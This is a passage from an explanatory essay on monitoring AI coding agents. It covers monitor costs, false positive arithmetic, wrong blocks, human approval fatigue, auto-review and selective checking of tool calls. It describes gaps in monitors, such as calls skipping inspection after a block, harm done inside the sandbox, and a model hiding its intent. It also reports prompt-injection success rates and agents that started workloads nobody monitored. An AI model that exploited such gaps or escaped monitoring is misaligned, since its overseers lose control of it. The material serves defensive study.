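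The design of the check matters at least as much as the model. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested safeguards on agents that carry out physical tasks. On harmless tasks, the slowest safeguard made the agent take about 20 times as long, while the fastest shortened the average run by 9%, perhaps because blocked tasks ended early.

### Paying for what the monitor reads

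An agent's reasoning can be much longer than its tool calls, so reading it can greatly increase the amount of text a monitor has to process. If an agent writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each of 200 calls, a monitor that reads only the latest reasoning at each call processes 100,000 tokens over the session. A monitor that rereads all the reasoning at each call processes about 10 million, because the text grows from 500 tokens at the first call to 100,000 at the last.

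OpenAI's Decisions API, a service for quick judgements, opened for public testing in October 2026 and charges $0.10 per million input tokens, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT版Jev来了，一口气四连更* (2026). At that price, reading the reasoning would cost about one cent per session in the first case and a dollar in the second. The harness can reduce the cost by reusing computation for text that hasn't changed since the last check.

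The extra text adds less to the delay than to the cost, because a model can process its input in parallel but has to write its output one token at a time. A first stage that answers with a single token is therefore fast even on a long transcript. If the monitor has to reason at length, the delay grows too.

A monitor that reads only the latest reasoning has little text to process, but it can miss evidence such as GPT-6 Astra's earlier requests for approval. A harness could keep a short running list of what the agent has said about permission. Wu and colleagues condensed their evidence in a similar way. Their median report on a command's effects was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record.

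Even so, their approver cost about two and a half times as much to run as the agent it checked, $0.0135 per task against $0.0053. The agent was a cheap model, so the ratio would be lower for an expensive one. They estimate that auto mode's classifier cost at most $0.055 per task in the same tests, not counting the savings from reusing computation.

Customers used to pay for some of this checking. 凤凰网 reports that auto-review could use 2% to 10% of a subscriber's allowance before OpenAI made it free in October 2026. Anthropic had stopped charging most of its subscribers for the auto mode classifier in August. The companies still have to supply the computing power, but staged checks can greatly reduce how much is needed. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's classifiers for harmful model outputs, which originally added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. Giving all traffic a light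 check and analysing only the suspicious part in depth cut this to about 1%.

### How small error rates build up

At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode, a monitor wrongly blocks one permitted call in 250. If an agent makes 200 permitted calls that the monitor checks, and the errors are independent, then

chance of at least one wrong block = 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

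At a false positive rate of 2%, the chance would be 98%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the classifier misunderstands what a user has authorised, it may wrongly block several calls in the same session for the same reason. Fewer than 55% of sessions would then contain a wrong block, but those sessions would contain more of them. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, right or wrong. Independent errors at a rate of 0.4% would produce that figure in sessions of only 26 checked calls.

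The false positive rate also doesn't tell an operator how many blocks are correct, because that depends on how common unauthorised calls are. Suppose one call in 1,000 is unauthorised and the monitor catches 83% of those, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test. Out of 100,000 calls, it would correctly block 83 of the 100 unauthorised ones and wrongly block about 400 of the 99,900 permitted ones. Only 83 of the 483 blocks, or 17%, would be correct. The same monitor looks very different at other frequencies:

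| Unauthorised calls | Correct blocks per 100,000 calls | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

Nobody knows how often agents attempt unauthorised actions, and the frequency will vary with the agent and the work. One in 1,000 is a plausible order of magnitude, since OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of Astra's attempts at the final step of past coding tasks. At that frequency, a monitor with the same recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.08% for even half its blocks to be correct, which is a fifth of the rate Anthropic measured.

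As agents attempt fewer unauthorised actions, a larger share of blocks will be wrong even if the monitor doesn't change. Users will mostly notice the wrong blocks, so they may come to see the monitor as an obstacle even though the few correct blocks it still makes are important.

### What a wrong block does to the task

Anthropic expects a wrong block to cost the agent a single retry, but the evidence from other systems is mixed.

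*LEANGUARD* (2026) supports Anthropic's view. It tests a guard that checks each call against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks on a standard benchmark without the guard, and 70.9% when the guard gave an explanation for each denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They completed 68.9% when the guard gave no explanations, a drop much less likely to be due to chance. The effect of the guard with explanations varied between agents, from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5.

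The costs were far higher for AgentWatcher, the monitor of outside influence tested in *Influence Is Not Authority*. In the test where it cut successful attacks from 16% to 0% and useful task completion from 60% to 28%, the researchers ran the same 200 inputs with the monitor off and on. It therefore prevented 32 attacks at a net cost of 64 completed tasks, or two for every attack prevented. (The two sets of runs were separate, so some of the difference could be random variation.)

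Part of the loss may come from how AgentWatcher responds when it flags a call. It cancels the call and removes the earlier tool results from the agent's context, so the agent loses information it had already gathered. A less drastic response might have preserved more of the work. The ratio could also be quite different in ordinary use, where both attacks and the suspicious text that triggers the monitor are rarer.

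The same researchers studied what agents did after another monitor, AttriGuard, blocked their calls. AttriGuard tests whether the agent would still make a call if outside text had less influence on it. They ran 14 tasks repeatedly. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard cut the unauthorised outcome they were tracking from 17 of 70 runs to 2. It blocked 13 unauthorised calls of the relevant kind, and after 12 of those blocks the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. But it also blocked 9 authorised calls, and in all 9 cases the user's intended outcome was lost. If an agent has already chosen the right action, there may be no safer alternative. These are small numbers from one monitor, but they are evidence against assuming that an agent can recover from a wrong block just by retrying.

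Blocking can also cause later calls to go unchecked. In the version of AttriGuard that the researchers tested, some interventions left the software in a state that let the next group of calls skip the usual inspection. Of 168 sensitive calls in the protected runs, 18 ran unchecked for this reason.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the effect of checking calls on safe completion depended on the kind of task. On a benchmark where every task carries some risk of harm, their approver reduced harmful outcomes from 20% of tasks to 7%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 57% to 49%, because the agent more often declined or stopped to ask. With auto mode's design, safe completion was 44%. On their other benchmark, where the user asked for a command that secretly damaged a file, blocking the command and explaining why raised safe completion from 18% to 61%.

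Fixed permissions can also stop legitimate work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that read a task and select in advance the permissions the agent needs. Claude Haiku left out at least one necessary permission in 11% of tasks, and RoBERTa-large, a much older language model, did so in 21%. If the software enforced those selections, those tasks would fail unless someone granted the missing permissions.

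Monitors wrongly block many calls because of the context around a call rather than the call itself. *StepGuard* (2026) analyses 307 false positives from a monitor that checks calls before they run. In 79 of them, about a quarter, the agent had encountered something suspicious and handled it safely, but the monitor still flagged the call. A monitor that reads reasoning could easily make this mistake when an agent writes that it has noticed an injected instruction and will ignore it.

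### What people catch when they approve calls themselves

The traditional alternative is to ask the user before each risky call. A call is then wrongly blocked only if the user chooses to block it, but reviewing the calls takes a great deal of attention, and people quickly stop doing it carefully.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and a research company recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did nothing dangerous.) Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. The testers stopped 13.6% of them and auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic's figures give this breakdown:

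| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having these testers review commands in addition to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. The testers also became less careful as they worked, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

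Anthropic ran this study on its own product, with planted commands. Because those commands were clearly dangerous, the study mainly measures whether people read the prompts. It doesn't show whether people or auto mode would be better at judging if "clean up the PR" authorises a force-push, which is the kind of question auto mode often gets wrong. The testers might have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, or less careful because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked in this study.

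Evidence from real use also suggests that people pay little attention to permission prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem willing to scrutinise an agent's intentions when they are asked less often and about more of the work. That is a reason to save human approval for a few important decisions.

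Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the check. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff. Without a monitor, even an imperfect one, users like these would often have no check at all.

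Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, and the sample contains only flagged sessions, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work people did in each mode.

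### Auto-review and selective checking

OpenAI's auto-review avoids most of the delay and wrongly blocked work by leaving most calls unchecked. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. Auto-review denied 7 actions, and the agent found a safer route after 4 of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. OpenAI found that, across its internal use, sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than under manual approval.

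The reviewer, which doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning, is GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, at least as OpenAI described it in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues report its recall on several test sets:

| Test set | Recall |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections that run outside code, leak secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| The same, plus destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% |
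| The hard version of MonitoringBench, a set of agent records | 96.1% |

Most of the misses in the broader set of prompt injections were actions the reviewer judged too minor to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. The MonitoringBench result counts a whole run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, so it doesn't show that the reviewer would have stopped the harmful action itself.

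The gap was larger in an outside test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on both companies' coding agents. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when auto-review was on, so auto-review prevented roughly two-thirds of them. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so most of that advantage came from the models rather than the classifier. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

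Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not guarantee security. It can make mistakes, especially when someone is trying to deceive it, and a model that hides its intent could submit a request that looks harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Choosing which calls to check

Selective checking can also make a larger share of blocks correct, if unauthorised calls are concentrated among those that cross a boundary. Return to the example of 100,000 calls, 100 of them unauthorised. Suppose that 7,200 cross the sandbox boundary, the same share as in OpenAI's snapshot, and that these include 80 of the unauthorised ones. With the same error rates, and 6 seconds for each check, the results would be:

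| | Unauthorised calls blocked | Permitted calls blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every call | 83 | 400 | 17% | 167 hours |
| Check boundary crossings only | 66 | 28 | 70% | 12 hours |

With selective checking, the operator gives up 17 correct blocks and avoids about 370 wrong ones. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of selective checking, because calls that cross a boundary look riskier and a monitor may wrongly block more of them. At auto-review's apparent false positive rate of 0.9%, about half of the blocks would be correct. The result also depends heavily on where the boundary lies. If only 40 of the 100 unauthorised calls crossed it, the monitor would catch 33.

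If operators see too many routine approval requests, OpenAI advises them to adjust what the agent can do without review instead of making the reviewer more lenient. An operator might let the agent write to one extra folder or run a project's tests without asking, but should avoid rules as broad as allowing every Python command.

Another option is to check only actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and permanent deletions. This fits the case for checking before execution, since later review can deal with most reversible mistakes. But the harness has to recognise these actions first, and a command's text may not show what it will delete. The two rules also leave different gaps:

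| | Login with the found password | Edit that reuses last month's figures | Deleting the only copy of a project file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every call | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Check boundary crossings | Checked if the billing database is outside the boundary | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Check irreversible actions | Probably unchecked, because a login changes nothing | Unchecked | Checked if the harness recognises the deletion |

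The login shows why reversibility is a poor guide to whether an action is permitted. It leaves the database unchanged, but once the sales department has seen the figures, the disclosure can't be undone. The edit shows that an important action can fall outside both rules.

Wu and colleagues note that in Codex's default sandbox, most of the harms in their benchmarks would never reach auto-review, because the damage happens inside the workspace. Claude Code exempts project edits from checking, which has the same effect. Selective checking can also miss a series of individually permitted steps that together do something the user never allowed.

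OpenAI relies on later review to cover what auto-review doesn't check. Its staff must use auto-review with Codex, and the company also monitors that work afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). But EconoTimes reports that some monitored agents started other workloads that weren't monitored. OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically stop any workload without a valid safety case, which would have to specify how the company monitors that workload.
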